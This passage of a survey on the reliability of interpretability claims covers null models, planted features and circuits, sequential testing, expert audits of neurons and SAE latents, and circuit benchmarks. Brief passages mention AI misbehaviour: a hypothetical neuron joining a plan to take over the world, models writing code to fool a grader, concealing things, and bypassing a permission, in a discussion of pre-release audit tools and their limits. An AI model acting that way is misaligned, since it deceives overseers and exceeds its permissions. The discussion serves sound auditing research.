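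They also tested 16 deliberately meaningless units, such as random directions. None passed, but with only 16, the true pass rate for such units could be as high as 17%. They then ablated the 150 most strongly linked latents from each layer, and counted a link as supported if ablation hurt predictions of the linked token significantly more than other predictions. Ablation supported the link for 45% of the 405 latents they could evaluate, and for 0.5% of control latents with similar activity. The association is therefore informative, but more than half of the passing latents they evaluated had no support from ablation. Some of these may have real effects that are too small for the test to detect.

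### Null models

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 brain-scanning study. Researchers showed a dead salmon photographs of people in social situations and analysed the scans with the usual methods. Some regions of its brain appeared to respond to the emotions in the photographs, because the analysis tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. The salmon was a null model, since any response detected in its brain had to be an error.

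For a neural network, the obvious null model is the same architecture with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns this into a test. The researcher applies the interpretability method to the trained network and to B networks with random weights, and scores the result each time. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

The paper's example trains simple classifiers on the activations of BERT to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. Classifiers for every layer beat guessing by a wide margin, but none did significantly better than classifiers trained on 20 versions of BERT with random weights. For identifying parts of speech, classifiers for the middle layers did significantly better than those trained on the random versions.

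With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. A layer is significant at the 5% level only if it does better than all 20, and no layer can be significant after a Bonferroni correction for testing 12 layers. That correction lowers the threshold to 0.05/12, or 1/240, which requires at least 239 random networks.

The classifiers found real information in the random networks. A network with random weights still gives different words different activations, so a classifier can learn that the activations for "terrible" go with negative reviews. But the comparison undermines the claim that BERT acquired this information through training, or that finding it explains how BERT works.

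In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. For each SAE, Llama 3.1 70B wrote descriptions of 100 randomly chosen latents and scored them by fuzzing. In many settings, especially in the larger models, scores for the random copies were close to those for the trained models. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave a trained model a new random vector every time a token occurred, so that no token had a consistent representation. Scores for this control were close to chance, which shows that the method can give low scores when there is nothing consistent to describe.

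Most of the random networks' latents were simple. One fired on "papers" and another on "trainers", and the description "fires on the word 'papers'" would be true of the first. Other descriptions overstated what the latent responded to. For example, a latent whose strongest examples were all the token "Stark", from "Starkville", "Stark Raving" and "Tony Stark", received a description about people or entities with authority over something.

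Heap and colleagues found that one measure did distinguish the trained models from the random ones, namely how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. The spread stayed low in the random copies but grew in the later layers of the trained models, as we would expect if later layers represent more abstract properties. They conclude that a high average score isn't evidence that SAEs find more in trained models than in random ones, but they don't claim that SAEs find nothing more. A researcher who wants to attribute a score to training should therefore report the score on a random network next to the score on the trained one, and give more weight to latents that respond to many different words with a common meaning.

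Researchers can also randomise the SAE and leave the network intact, to test whether training the SAE matters. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) fixed parts of SAEs at random values and trained the rest. They report in their abstract that these baselines score close to ordinary SAEs, with 0.87 against 0.90 for descriptions and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts by changing latents.

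The comparison is weaker evidence against SAEs than the abstract suggests. The scores closest to those of ordinary SAEs came from a "soft-frozen" version, in which each latent's direction could move as long as its cosine similarity with its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or above. That is enough freedom for a direction that starts perpendicular to some feature to reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with it. With the directions fixed, the editing score was 0.57 to 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for ordinary SAEs, so training the directions did help. But the fixed random directions still scored much better than we might have expected, and if an SAE doesn't clearly beat them, its score isn't evidence that its directions mean anything.

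### Planted answers

A null model contains nothing to find, so it can reveal false positives but not false negatives. To measure both, researchers can build data or a network with known features, run the method, and compare its output with those features. Researchers have also done this for whole circuits, using ground-truth models whose circuits are known.

Korznikov and colleagues planted 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and made each data point a combination of about 20 of them. They trained SAEs with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active latents, to match the data. When some planted features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. Three of the types recovered only 7 to 9% of the planted features, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

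These figures are one minus the miss rate. Korznikov and colleagues looked for the closest latent to each planted feature. To measure false finds, they would also have to look for the closest planted feature to each latent and count the latents that don't resemble any. Both rates apply directly only to planted features. The planted features here were independent, whereas real ones are correlated, and Korznikov and colleagues think real networks would be harder.

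### Checking results as they come in

Interpretability researchers usually look at the results after a hundred prompts or so, run more if the answer is unclear, look for failures and revise the description. An ordinary confidence interval is valid only if the researcher chose the sample size in advance. When there is no real effect, someone who tests at the 5% level five times, at equal intervals as the data come in, and stops at the first significant result will get a false positive about 14% of the time.

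Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, adapts a remedy from statistics called a confidence sequence. It is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, that all contain the true value at the same time with a probability of at least 95%. A researcher can therefore stop whenever they like. The simplest version is for scores between 0 and 1. After n tests, the interval is the average score plus or minus

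√( ln(2/δₙ) / 2n ), where δₙ = 6 × 0.05 / (π²n²)

After 2,000 tests, the interval that allows checking at any time is ±0.070. A comparable interval for a sample size fixed in advance would be ±0.030, less than half as wide.

A second version recovers most of this loss when the scores vary little. For each possible value of the true average, an imaginary gambler bets against that value at odds that would be fair if it were correct. If the value is correct, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times the starting money. The interval therefore excludes every value whose gambler has reached that amount.

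Asiaee tested both versions on sets of 3 to 13 heads from the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small. The score was the normalised patching effect, the share of the lost behaviour that a set restores. The betting version needed 102 prompts to certify that the 13 heads restore at least 90% on average, and the simpler version needed 1,875. After 2,000 prompts, the betting interval was about ±0.005.

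A score can have a narrow interval and still be a poor measure. Three heads were also certified at 90%, although Wang and colleagues put 26 in the circuit. The three write the answer, and their output already reflects the work of earlier parts, like that of the neuron in the "Nobel Peace" example, so a high score doesn't show that they are sufficient by themselves. Asiaee also capped each prompt's score at 100%, which hides any prompts on which the patched heads favour the right name more strongly than the model does.

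Researchers can also test more often where they expect failures without biasing the average. For example, they can draw 70% of their tests from the original distribution and 30% from wherever they expect problems, then weight each result by the test's probability under the original distribution divided by its probability under the mixture. No weight can exceed 1/0.7, or about 1.43, so one result can't dominate the average. In Asiaee's experiments, this method found failures faster but was slower to certify an explanation that was already accurate, needing 131 tests instead of 64 in one case.

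These guarantees apply to a fixed claim. If a description fails and the researcher rewrites it, the new version is a new claim, and a fair test of it needs new texts, because the researcher wrote it to fit the old ones. The simplest solution is to revise freely on one set of texts and test only the final description on another. A researcher who wants to test every version can divide the allowance for error among them, for example by using a 99% interval for each of five versions instead of a 95% one.

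### Comparing two methods

Suppose two methods, A and B, each describe the same 200 randomly chosen latents, and the same judge applies the same criterion to all 400 descriptions in random order. The judge rejects 60 of A's descriptions (30%) and 44 of B's (22%). If we treat these as two separate samples, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in rejection rates, A minus B, runs from about −1 to 17 percentage points, so B's lower rejection rate could be due to chance.

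But both methods described the same latents, some of which are hard for any method to describe. Suppose the judge rejected both descriptions for 36 latents, only A's for 24 and only B's for 8. The 36 latents on which both failed don't show which method is better. A paired analysis uses only the disagreements, and the interval for B's lead becomes about 3 to 13 points. Asiaee recommends the same for interventions: run both explanations on the same inputs and analyse the difference in each score.

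The same judge can make mistakes at different rates on the two methods. If we apply the earlier correction, with s = 80% and f = 15%, to both methods, A's error rate becomes 23% and B's becomes 11%. But suppose B writes longer, more fluent descriptions, and the judge therefore rejects only 5% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones. B's corrected error rate is then (0.22 − 0.05) / (0.60 − 0.05), or 31%, which is worse than A's 23%.

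Fiedler found this kind of reversal in real data from judges grading two models' answers to exam questions. On biology questions, one judge's s − f was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for the other's. In one subject, a correction that used the same s and f for both models confidently favored the wrong model. In simulations, the shared correction was worse than no correction when the two values of s − f were far enough apart. Researchers therefore need expert labels for both methods.

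Correcting each method's score separately often leaves too much uncertainty to tell which method is better. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), the interval for one corrected difference ran from −0.146 to +0.197. The paper recommends this correction mainly when direct paired ratings are unavailable or too expensive. It also reports how many of the judge's verdicts would have to change to erase each difference. One difference would disappear if 7 of 600 verdicts changed, and another if 50 did. In our example, B's lead of 16 descriptions would disappear if the judge had rejected 16 more of B's.

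When two methods propose their own candidates, the number they propose can affect their error rates. If method A proposes 100 candidates and 10 are wrong, its error rate is 10%. If method B proposes 1,000 and 200 are wrong, its error rate is 20%, but it has found 800 correct candidates and A has found 90. A's error rate may be lower because A proposed only the easy candidates. A fairer test compares the error rates on each method's 100 most confident candidates, or at several list lengths.

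Comparing lists of equal length still doesn't show what each method missed. To measure that, researchers need a set of things both methods should find, such as planted features, or properties they can label independently, like the first letter of a word. Suppose there are 50 such properties. If A finds 10 of them with one false candidate and B finds 40 with six, the error rates are 9% (1 of 11) and 13% (6 of 46), and the miss rates are 80% and 20%. Someone who needs to trust each finding might prefer A, but someone searching for a dangerous property would want B.

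When a method trains a dictionary, its results also depend on the random starting point. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that the difference between two types of SAE can be smaller than the difference between two runs of the same type, and that few published comparisons have rigorously accounted for this. An interval estimated from two hundred latents in one dictionary applies only to that dictionary, not to the method. Researchers should train several dictionaries with each method, sample latents from all of them, and check whether the gap between the methods is larger than the gap between runs of the same method.

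Finally, a comparison of two methods should include a trivial baseline scored on the same items. For descriptions, the baseline could be a rule that ignores the description, like the rules based on marked tokens that beat the language models at fuzzing. For SAEs, it could be fixed random directions, and for claims about what the network learned in training, a copy of the network with random weights. If the baseline scores close to both methods, the measure can't separate good candidates from bad ones, and a small lead on it is not a reason to prefer either method.

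## How often feature claims have turned out wrong

Few studies have measured how often feature claims fail across a large set of units, and each counted something different.

### GPT-4's most confident descriptions

In 2023 GPT-4 wrote a description of each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* reported that the vast majority of the descriptions scored poorly, although more than 1,000 scored at least 0.8. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) put the number scoring at least 0.8 at about 1,700 and tested a random 300 of them. Those 1,700 are about 0.6% of the neurons, so the test results apply only to the method's best candidates.

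Huang and colleagues treated each description as a claim that the neuron activates above zero on every text that fits the description and on no other text. GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted each description and wrote a sentence containing each one. To find activations that the description missed, the researchers searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether each piece fitted the description. They checked the sentences by hand, found more than 95% of them valid, and removed the invalid and ambiguous ones.

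On average, a neuron fired on 64% of the texts that fitted its description (precision), and the description covered 50% of the test texts on which the neuron fired (recall). The F1 score, which combines the two, was 0.56, compared with zero when the researchers paired descriptions with random neurons. The descriptions were therefore informative, but more than a third of the firings they predicted didn't happen.

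The precision figure is stronger evidence against the descriptions than the recall figure, because a text counted as a failure only if the neuron had no positive activation on the relevant words. The same low threshold makes the recall figure harsher, because even the faintest activation counts against a description that doesn't cover it. Recall also depends on which texts are in the test. If a neuron fires on 13 of 20 texts that fit its description and on 13 other texts in the test, recall is 13/26, or 50%. If it fired on 26 other texts, recall would be 13/39, or 33%. A recall of 50% therefore doesn't mean that the description covers half of the neuron's ordinary firings.

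A high score from GPT-4 could hide these errors because the 2023 test used only ten excerpts per neuron, five of them random. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that fires only on "2000" but has the description "years 2000 and 2001". If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random excerpts contains it is about 0.5%, so the wrong description will almost always get a perfect score. Half the texts written to fit the description would contain "2001", and testing on those would lower its precision to 50%. Within the group of 300, the GPT-4 score correlated at −0.1 with F1, so a higher score didn't indicate a better description. But all the scores were between 0.8 and 1, and a range that narrow makes a correlation hard to detect.

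Some of the wrong descriptions were close to a better one. A neuron described as firing on "days of the week" also fired on "Google" and "Facebook" when they followed the word "on", and the days it missed did not follow "on". Another, described as firing on "small or minor changes, issues or improvements", responded similarly to "drastic", "major" and "profound". Huang and colleagues looked through 100 descriptions that had missed some firings and found at least six in which the neuron fired on the opposite of what the description named. In most cases, however, the extra firings formed a coherent concept with no clear relationship to the description.

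Huang and colleagues then tested whether the neurons carry the concepts in their descriptions. They chose six common concepts, such as numbers, locations and verbs, and wrote prompts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, such as "The capital of Canada is". They replaced the activations of some of a layer's neurons with the values from a prompt about another country, and counted how often the model gave the other country's capital. When they chose the neurons by GPT-4's descriptions and scores, the swap worked about as often as with random neurons, except for numbers, where it worked more often. It worked far more often when they chose neurons whose activations tracked the concept on the test prompts. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that tracked the concept best accounted for 80% of the effect.

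So the relevant neurons existed, but the descriptions were a poor way to find them, which matters to anyone who wants to use descriptions to decide which neurons to edit. This is weaker evidence that any particular description is wrong. Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the answer, so even a neuron with a perfect description would have failed that test.

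### Three experts and 16,384 latents

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, asked three experts to judge descriptions of the latents in an SAE for layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B. Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had each described all 16,384 latents. The experts, who had one to three years of experience in interpretability, worked separately for about two hours each. For each latent they inspected, they saw 20 texts from four levels of activation, the three descriptions and the descriptions' scores.

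A latent counted as well explained if the descriptions matched the pattern in all its examples and distinguished those examples from other text. The experts sorted the failures by cause. A latent was "noisy" if its examples had no coherent pattern, which they attributed to the SAE. If there was a pattern but the descriptions missed it, they attributed the failure to the models that wrote the descriptions. The last category was for pairs of latents that divided one concept arbitrarily. For example, one expert found a latent that fired on words starting with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which had its own latent. Each latent's description looked accurate on its own.

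The experts labelled only a small number of latents by hand. A classifier extended each expert's labels to the rest.

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latents with a final label by hand | 88 | 85 | 106 |
| Well explained, hand labels only | 47% | 47% | 58% |
| Well explained, all 16,384 latents | 51% | 46% | 45% |
| Noisy, hand labels only | 18% | 24% | 24% |
| Noisy, all 16,384 latents | 43% | 45% | 46% |

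The three experts' results for the whole dictionary are similar. About half the latents are well explained, and noisy latents make up 84% to 89% of the failures. But a classifier assigned more than 99% of these labels, and the share of noisy latents is roughly double the share in the experts' hand labels. The higher share could be correct, because the hand-labelled latents were not a random sample. The software picked latents that were typical of a cluster, then ones that were hard to classify, so the experts may have seen few of the obviously noisy ones.

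The classifier may also have been wrong. To check, one of the researchers labelled the 233 latents that at least one expert had labelled by hand, without seeing the experts' labels. Claude Opus 4.8 labelled them separately, and the researcher consulted its reasons before choosing a final label. The comparison used macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the five categories. The experts' hand labels scored between 0.60 and 0.65, compared with 0.23 to 0.29 for the classifier's.

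The classifier probably performs better on typical latents than it did in this test. The software had often chosen the test latents because they were hard to classify, and the two rarest categories, with only 27 of the 233 latents between them, determine two fifths of the score. Still, the classifier never read the example texts. It used 11 numbers for each latent, which summarised the description scores, the agreement between the three descriptions and the latent's activity. The experts were supposed to check automatic scores, but the classifier relied largely on those scores to extend the experts' judgement.

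The result near one half may also be partly due to a software setting. Before the experts judged any descriptions, the software set aside latents with low average scores as needing revision. Kim and colleagues chose the default cut-off partly because it splits the latents into roughly equal groups, well-explained and not. All three experts used the same procedure, so their agreement about the whole dictionary is less independent than it looks.

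The experts' agreement on individual latents is more informative. Kim and colleagues measured it with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The values ranged from 0.48 to 0.66, which would correspond to agreement on 74% and 83% of latents if there were only two equally common categories. They are probably quite uncertain, because only 33 latents had hand labels from more than one expert. The experts differed mainly in how strictly they separated well-explained latents from noisy ones, and the headline figure depends on where they draw that line.

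The experts may also have missed patterns. One expert read a latent's descriptions before its examples, saw the word "missing", found few matching examples and marked the latent for revision. On a closer look, the expert saw that the examples expressed the idea in other words, such as "citation omitted", and changed the label. The experts could not enter new text to see whether a latent fired, which one of them said would have settled some questions.

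The study compared the experts' judgements with a rule that used only the automatic scores. The rule accepted 84% of the well-explained latents, but it also accepted 58% of the noisy ones. If 45 of every 100 latents are well explained and 45 are noisy, which is close to the experts' totals, the rule would accept about 38 of the first group and 26 of the second, so about 41% of the latents it accepted would be noisy. This figure is rough, because the 58% and 84% come from the difficult latents and the equal split comes mostly from the classifier. Still, like the simple rules that beat language models at fuzzing without reading the descriptions, it is evidence that a high score alone is a poor reason to accept a description.

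### From 1.7% to 70% and 90%

A neuron can have one clear meaning even if its description is wrong. The neuron described as detecting "small or minor changes" may instead respond to the size of a change. Cammarata's 2026 audits concern the neurons' meanings, so the 2023 descriptions could still have a high error rate.

The 1.7% is the share of GPT-2 XL neurons whose descriptions captured more than half the variation in their activity. The 70% is the share of a random sample of 500 neurons that Cammarata, with the help of newer AI tools, judged to have one main meaning. Random error in a sample that size is only about four percentage points either way. The network didn't change between the two audits, so the rise must come from the tools, the criterion or the judge.

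We could separate these causes if we also knew what share of the 500 neurons the new tools can describe in a way that passes the 2023 test, and what share would have counted as having one main meaning with only the 2023 tools. Without those figures, we have to rely on indirect evidence.

There is good evidence that the scores depend on the tools used to write the descriptions. OpenAI found in 2023 that revising descriptions in light of counterexamples raised the scores, as did using a stronger model. GPT-4's descriptions were also worse than those written by people. Han and colleagues later roughly doubled generative accuracy by letting the explainer test its own hypotheses. We can't assume the 1.7% would also double, because a modest rise in typical scores can more than double the number of neurons above a high cut-off.

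The criterion probably accounts for much of the rise too. A person can see one main meaning in a neuron that fires on the *Titanic* and on other voyages, but a description of that meaning may still be a poor guide to how strongly the neuron fires on each word. When Chen reused the 2023 descriptions for 400 of these neurons with a newer scorer, the average correlation rose only from 0.160 to 0.197, so better scoring doesn't close this gap by itself. That leaves the descriptions and the criterion as the main explanations for low scores, and both were different for the 70% figure.

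The estimate of about 90% for Qwen3-32B also differs because it concerns a newer network and counts each neuron's positive and negative activations, called poles, separately. If every neuron had two unrelated meanings, one for each sign, 0% of neurons and 100% of poles would have a single meaning. thezvi makes the general point that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable.

Some of the difference between networks may be real. Cammarata reports that almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1 were easy to interpret, but that 99 to 100% were easy to interpret once the architecture was changed, with the same training data and number of parameters. OpenAI had also found in 2023 that networks with different activation functions got better description scores.

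The Qwen audit classified about another 7% of poles as having two related jobs and left 2 to 4% unexplained. In a footnote, Cammarata writes that the share with one job depends on how far down the activations one looks and on what counts as "one thing". In smaller samples, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures when judged by their strong activations. This criterion is easier to meet than having one main job, since a neuron with two related jobs passes it. Cammarata doesn't think a single score is very important, but added one because early readers wanted a rough number.

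*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to concentrate on strong activations. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each run of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. If the network barely depends on weak activations, a description that ignores them loses little. But this average could hide large effects on rare inputs, so it doesn't show that weak activations never matter.

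They also tested descriptions written by AI agents. Using a description, a judge model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text contains few near misses. Precision would also be lower for neurons that rarely fire. If 3% of passages activated a neuron and the judge were right about 95% of both active and silent passages, only 37% of its positive answers would be correct.

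Their second test is harder to pass without a good description. They ablated a neuron, then replaced its strong activations with values that a model had predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that replacing those activations could repair, so the description must capture much of what the network uses. They also wrote texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text. This shows that the descriptions name strong triggers, though they may miss others.

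Tigges and colleagues define a neuron's meaning by its role in the network, not by the similarity of the texts that activate it. They group the neuron's important firings by which earlier neurons drive them and which later neurons use the output. Most neurons had only one group, or one that mattered far more than the others. They acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

### Nanda's objection

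Neel Nanda complained that Cammarata defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely. Looking at more examples is unlikely to settle this easily, because the two sides can agree on every example and still disagree about how many meanings the neuron has, as in the dispute over neuron 4e:55. Nanda also called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK.

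According to Hindustan Times, Nanda also worries that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they understand all of it. The newspaper's example is a neuron for pointed objects that becomes part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks.

Even if the audits' figures are right, they don't rule out rare second roles. If a neuron plays a second role in one firing out of 10,000, a researcher who looks at 100 random firings has about a 1% chance of seeing it. Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron of this general kind, which mostly concerns Colorado and occasionally tornadoes. Knowing the main meaning of nine neurons in ten could be very useful for tracing ordinary behaviour but inadequate for ruling out rare, dangerous behaviour.

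### What a neuron adds to the output

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, published by Anthropic) examines what neurons write to the residual stream instead of what activates them. A neuron adds a fixed vector multiplied by its activation, so its contribution changes only in sign and size, even if the inputs that activate it vary widely.

One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct fires on prompts about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on prompts about the author of the fourth Gospel. Someone reading those prompts would probably call it polysemantic, but in both cases it pushes the model toward outputting "John". The automatic description of when the neuron activates leaves out the name, so it misses what explains the neuron's behaviour.

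Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This suggests that much of the variety in a neuron's inputs is absent from its outputs, so descriptions based only on activating text use the more confusing part of the evidence. The 1% figure isn't an error rate for descriptions, and it doesn't show that 99% of neurons respond to only one kind of input.

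They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. To make a model get a fact wrong, they usually had to change many neurons, though these neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. Huang and colleagues likewise could not change an answer through any single neuron. So an accurate description of one neuron may tell us little about what the model will do.

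### Whether readings of activations help predict behaviour

A claim about a model's internals can also be correct but add nothing to what we could learn by reading the model's output. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Would This Change Your Answer?* with a system called CHIVE. It samples 30 responses from a model to each of many prompts, and another model picks out unexpected behaviour. For each case, an AI agent then runs 5 to 15 experiments, changing the prompt and measuring how often the behaviour still occurs. In one case, Gemma made a coding error, and the proposed explanation was that a function's parameter names had misled it. If so, renaming the parameters should prevent the error.

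The test uses only the measured results of these edits, because the written explanations may be partly wrong. Claude Opus 4.8 read the transcript and estimated the probability that a particular edit would change the behaviour. In some runs it could also make five calls to a tool that reads the model's activations. The tools were an SAE, an activation oracle (a model that answers questions about activations) and a natural-language autoencoder (which puts activations into words).

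None of the tools improved on the transcript alone. This held for two target models and three families of predictor, even when the researchers varied the settings and tried to get the predictor to use the tools better. Each tool had previously helped auditors in games where they investigated specially trained models, so the tools were not simply broken.

The readings helped in some cases. For the coding error, the natural-language autoencoder's reading was that the model was "likely generating a random integer between min and max", which pointed to the misleading parameter names. But other readings lacked the relevant information or misled the predictor, which cancelled out the gains. The readings nearly always included both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but these were usually already visible in the transcript. They almost never included a causal link between the two, so the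 predictor had to infer one from their association.

Anthropic uses similar tools when it audits its own models before release, and Karvonen and colleagues give several reasons why the result may not carry over:

- Most of the behaviours in CHIVE were simple, such as coding mistakes or odd choices in a story. More sophisticated behaviour, such as writing code to fool a grader, may have a clearer internal representation.
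- Audits often ask what a model believed, for example whether it knew that it was concealing something, and not what would have changed its behaviour. Such a reading can be valuable in itself.
- Auditors can concentrate on cases with unusually specific or surprising readings, which may contain more information than the average reading.

They don't regard these differences as a full defence. If the tools don't help auditors find simple causes that can be checked, there is reason to doubt that they help with causes that can't. Claims about a model's beliefs also often imply predictions. For example, saying that a model thought it was allowed to bypass a permission is reassuring only if the model wouldn't have bypassed it without that belief. Most published audits also lack a comparison with an auditor who read only the transcript, so we can't tell how much the tools contributed. Karvonen and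 colleagues conclude that causal claims based on these tools are only suggestive evidence, and recommend testing them by changing the prompt or the activations where possible.

### The measurements side by side

The last three rows of the table are results from earlier tests with new text and ablation. They give error rates in the strict sense, as does the row for Kim and colleagues if we treat every described latent as an accepted candidate. The other rows measure something else, such as the average fit of a description or the number of neurons that a person can summarise. The table omits Enkhbayar's claim from the knockoff study that 75% of latents are noise, because that procedure doesn't limit how many real latents it misses.

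| Source | What was counted | Criterion | Judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 300 GPT-2 XL neurons with description scores of at least 0.8 | The neuron fires on all text that fits and on no other text | GPT-3.5, with checks by hand | Precision 0.64, recall 0.50 |
| Huang and colleagues | GPT-2 XL neurons whose descriptions name one of six common concepts | Swapping activations swaps the answer | The model's output | Similar to random neurons, except for numbers |
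| Kim and colleagues | 16,384 latents in Gemma 2 9B | The descriptions match the examples and exclude other text | Three experts, with a classifier for over 99% of labels | 49–55% not well explained |
| Hindustan Times, on Cammarata | 500 random GPT-2 XL neurons | One main meaning | Cammarata, with AI tools | About 30% fail |
| Cammarata | Neuron poles in Qwen3-32B | One main job | Cammarata's team | About 10% fail |
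| Tigges and colleagues | Neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | The description predicts which passages activate the neuron | A judge model, against random text | 5% of answers wrong |
| Shone and Dunlap | Sampled cases of a neuron's output | The neuron doesn't add two unrelated concepts at once | Readings of the neuron's output vector | About 1% or fewer fail |
| Karvonen and colleagues | Edits to prompts | Readings of activations improve predictions of the edit's effect | The measured effect of the edit | No improvement |
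| Tian and colleagues | 1,347 latents in Gemma 2 2B with description scores of at least 0.9 | The latent fires on more than half of ten similar new passages | The latent's activation | 6% fail |
| Ma and colleagues | 248 latents that seemed to detect reasoning | The latent fires on reasoning however it is worded, and on nothing else | Gemini 3 Pro | All fail |
| *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* | 405 latents with a strong link to a particular next token | Ablation hurts predictions of that token more than others | A significance test | 55% lack support |

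## How often circuit claims have turned out wrong

Researchers have checked circuit claims by running search methods on networks with known circuits, by repeating searches to see whether they find the same circuit, and by retesting published claims. Only the tests on networks with known circuits give error rates, and those networks are tiny.

### Networks with planted circuits

A Tracr model is a compiled program, so its weights look nothing like those that training produces. *InterpBench* (2024) describes 86 small transformers that have known circuits and more natural weights. To make most of them, the researchers took a program, such as one that labels each word in a list as rare, common or frequent, and assigned each of its steps to a part of a new transformer. They then trained the transformer to do three things:

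- It had to give the program's answers.
- When the researchers replaced one step's value with its value on another input, in both the program and the transformer, the two answers had to match.
- When they did the same to a part with no step assigned to it, the answer had to stay the same.

Without the last requirement, parts outside the intended circuit affected the output.

Circuits in these trained models are harder to find than circuits in Tracr models. For 11 of the 16 main programs, ACDC ranked connections at least as well in the Tracr version as in the trained version. Good results on Tracr models therefore probably overstate how well a method works elsewhere.

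Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, counted the wrong and missing connections for three methods on the 16 trained networks. Two of the methods were EAP and EAP-IG. The third was their own CircuitLasso, which makes no interventions. It records activations and uses linear regression to predict each component from earlier ones, with a penalty that sets most of the weights to zero. The 16 circuits have 53 connections in total, and adding up the published counts gives these rates:

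| Method | Proposed connections that were wrong | Planted connections missed |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 44% | 67% |
| EAP-IG | 25% | 50% |
| CircuitLasso | 24% | 57% |

Yin and colleagues instead average the precision over networks, which gives 0.71 for CircuitLasso and 0.85 for EAP-IG. CircuitLasso's average includes three networks for which it proposed no connections, each counted as a precision of zero. Without them, its average would be 0.87.

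The rates are uncertain because the circuits are small. Nine of the 16 have only two connections, and EAP-IG found one of the two every time, so its nine misses probably share a systematic cause. About four fifths of its wrong connections came from two networks. The rates also depend on where a method draws its cutoff, since a looser cutoff would miss fewer connections but propose more wrong ones.

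*InterpBench* avoids the cutoff by scoring each method on the probability that it ranks a random connection in the circuit above a random one outside it. If we pick one of ACDC's 16 scores and one of EAP's at random, ACDC's is higher about 91% of the time. ACDC's score is higher than EAP-IG's 56% of the time, and the difference between those two methods was not statistically significant.

EAP may have done badly partly because these networks are unusual. EAP relies on gradients, and the researchers found that the gradients were very small, possibly because they had trained each network until it met the requirements perfectly. They argue that a method that fails on such simple networks will also fail on large language models, but a failure caused by tiny gradients might not carry over.

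The planted circuits are an imperfect answer key, because whether a circuit alone reproduces the behaviour depends on how the researchers disable the rest of the network and how close an answer must be to the original. When they replaced one part at a time with its average or its value on another input, almost no part outside the planted circuits mattered, but some did when they used zeros. In one network, replacing everything outside the circuit with averages left no answer within 0.05 of the original, although 84% were within 0.25.

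### Ranking methods without an answer key

Nobody knows the true circuits of ordinary language models, so benchmarks for them have to score something other than a match to the true circuit. *MIB* (2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which fixes the models, tasks and replacement prompts and measures faithfulness at a range of circuit sizes. According to *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026), the benchmark has two scores. The circuit performance ratio is the area under the curve of faithfulness against size, and the circuit-model distance is the area between that curve and perfect faithfulness. If a circuit favours the right answer 20% more strongly than the whole model does, the extra 20% improves the performance ratio but worsens the distance.

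The benchmark's developers found that attribution methods, including EAP and EAP-IG, and methods that learn a mask located circuits better than other approaches. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a version of EAP-IG had the best average performance. In a 2025 competition on the benchmark, combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects both worked particularly well, according to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025).

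A method's rank can change with the task. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared ACDC and EAP-IG circuits of the same size on a copying task in Pythia models. In models with more than 160 million parameters, ACDC's circuits kept 79 to 99% of the model's accuracy and EAP-IG's kept 2 to 15%. They attribute this to EAP-IG scoring each connection separately, which can select connections that don't join up. Ranking methods by faithfulness can also mislead, because Geng and colleagues found that the more faithful of two circuits is sometimes the worse one. The benchmark can therefore show which methods preserve behaviour best on its tasks, but not what share of their connections are wrong.

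### Repeating the search

If a search finds a different circuit in the same network each time, its results depend at least partly on something other than the network. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested for this with three standard tasks in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B. They resampled an existing set of prompts 100 times, with replacement, and ran the search on each sample. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in either. For example, two circuits of 100 connections each that share 72 have an overlap of 72/128, or 0.56.

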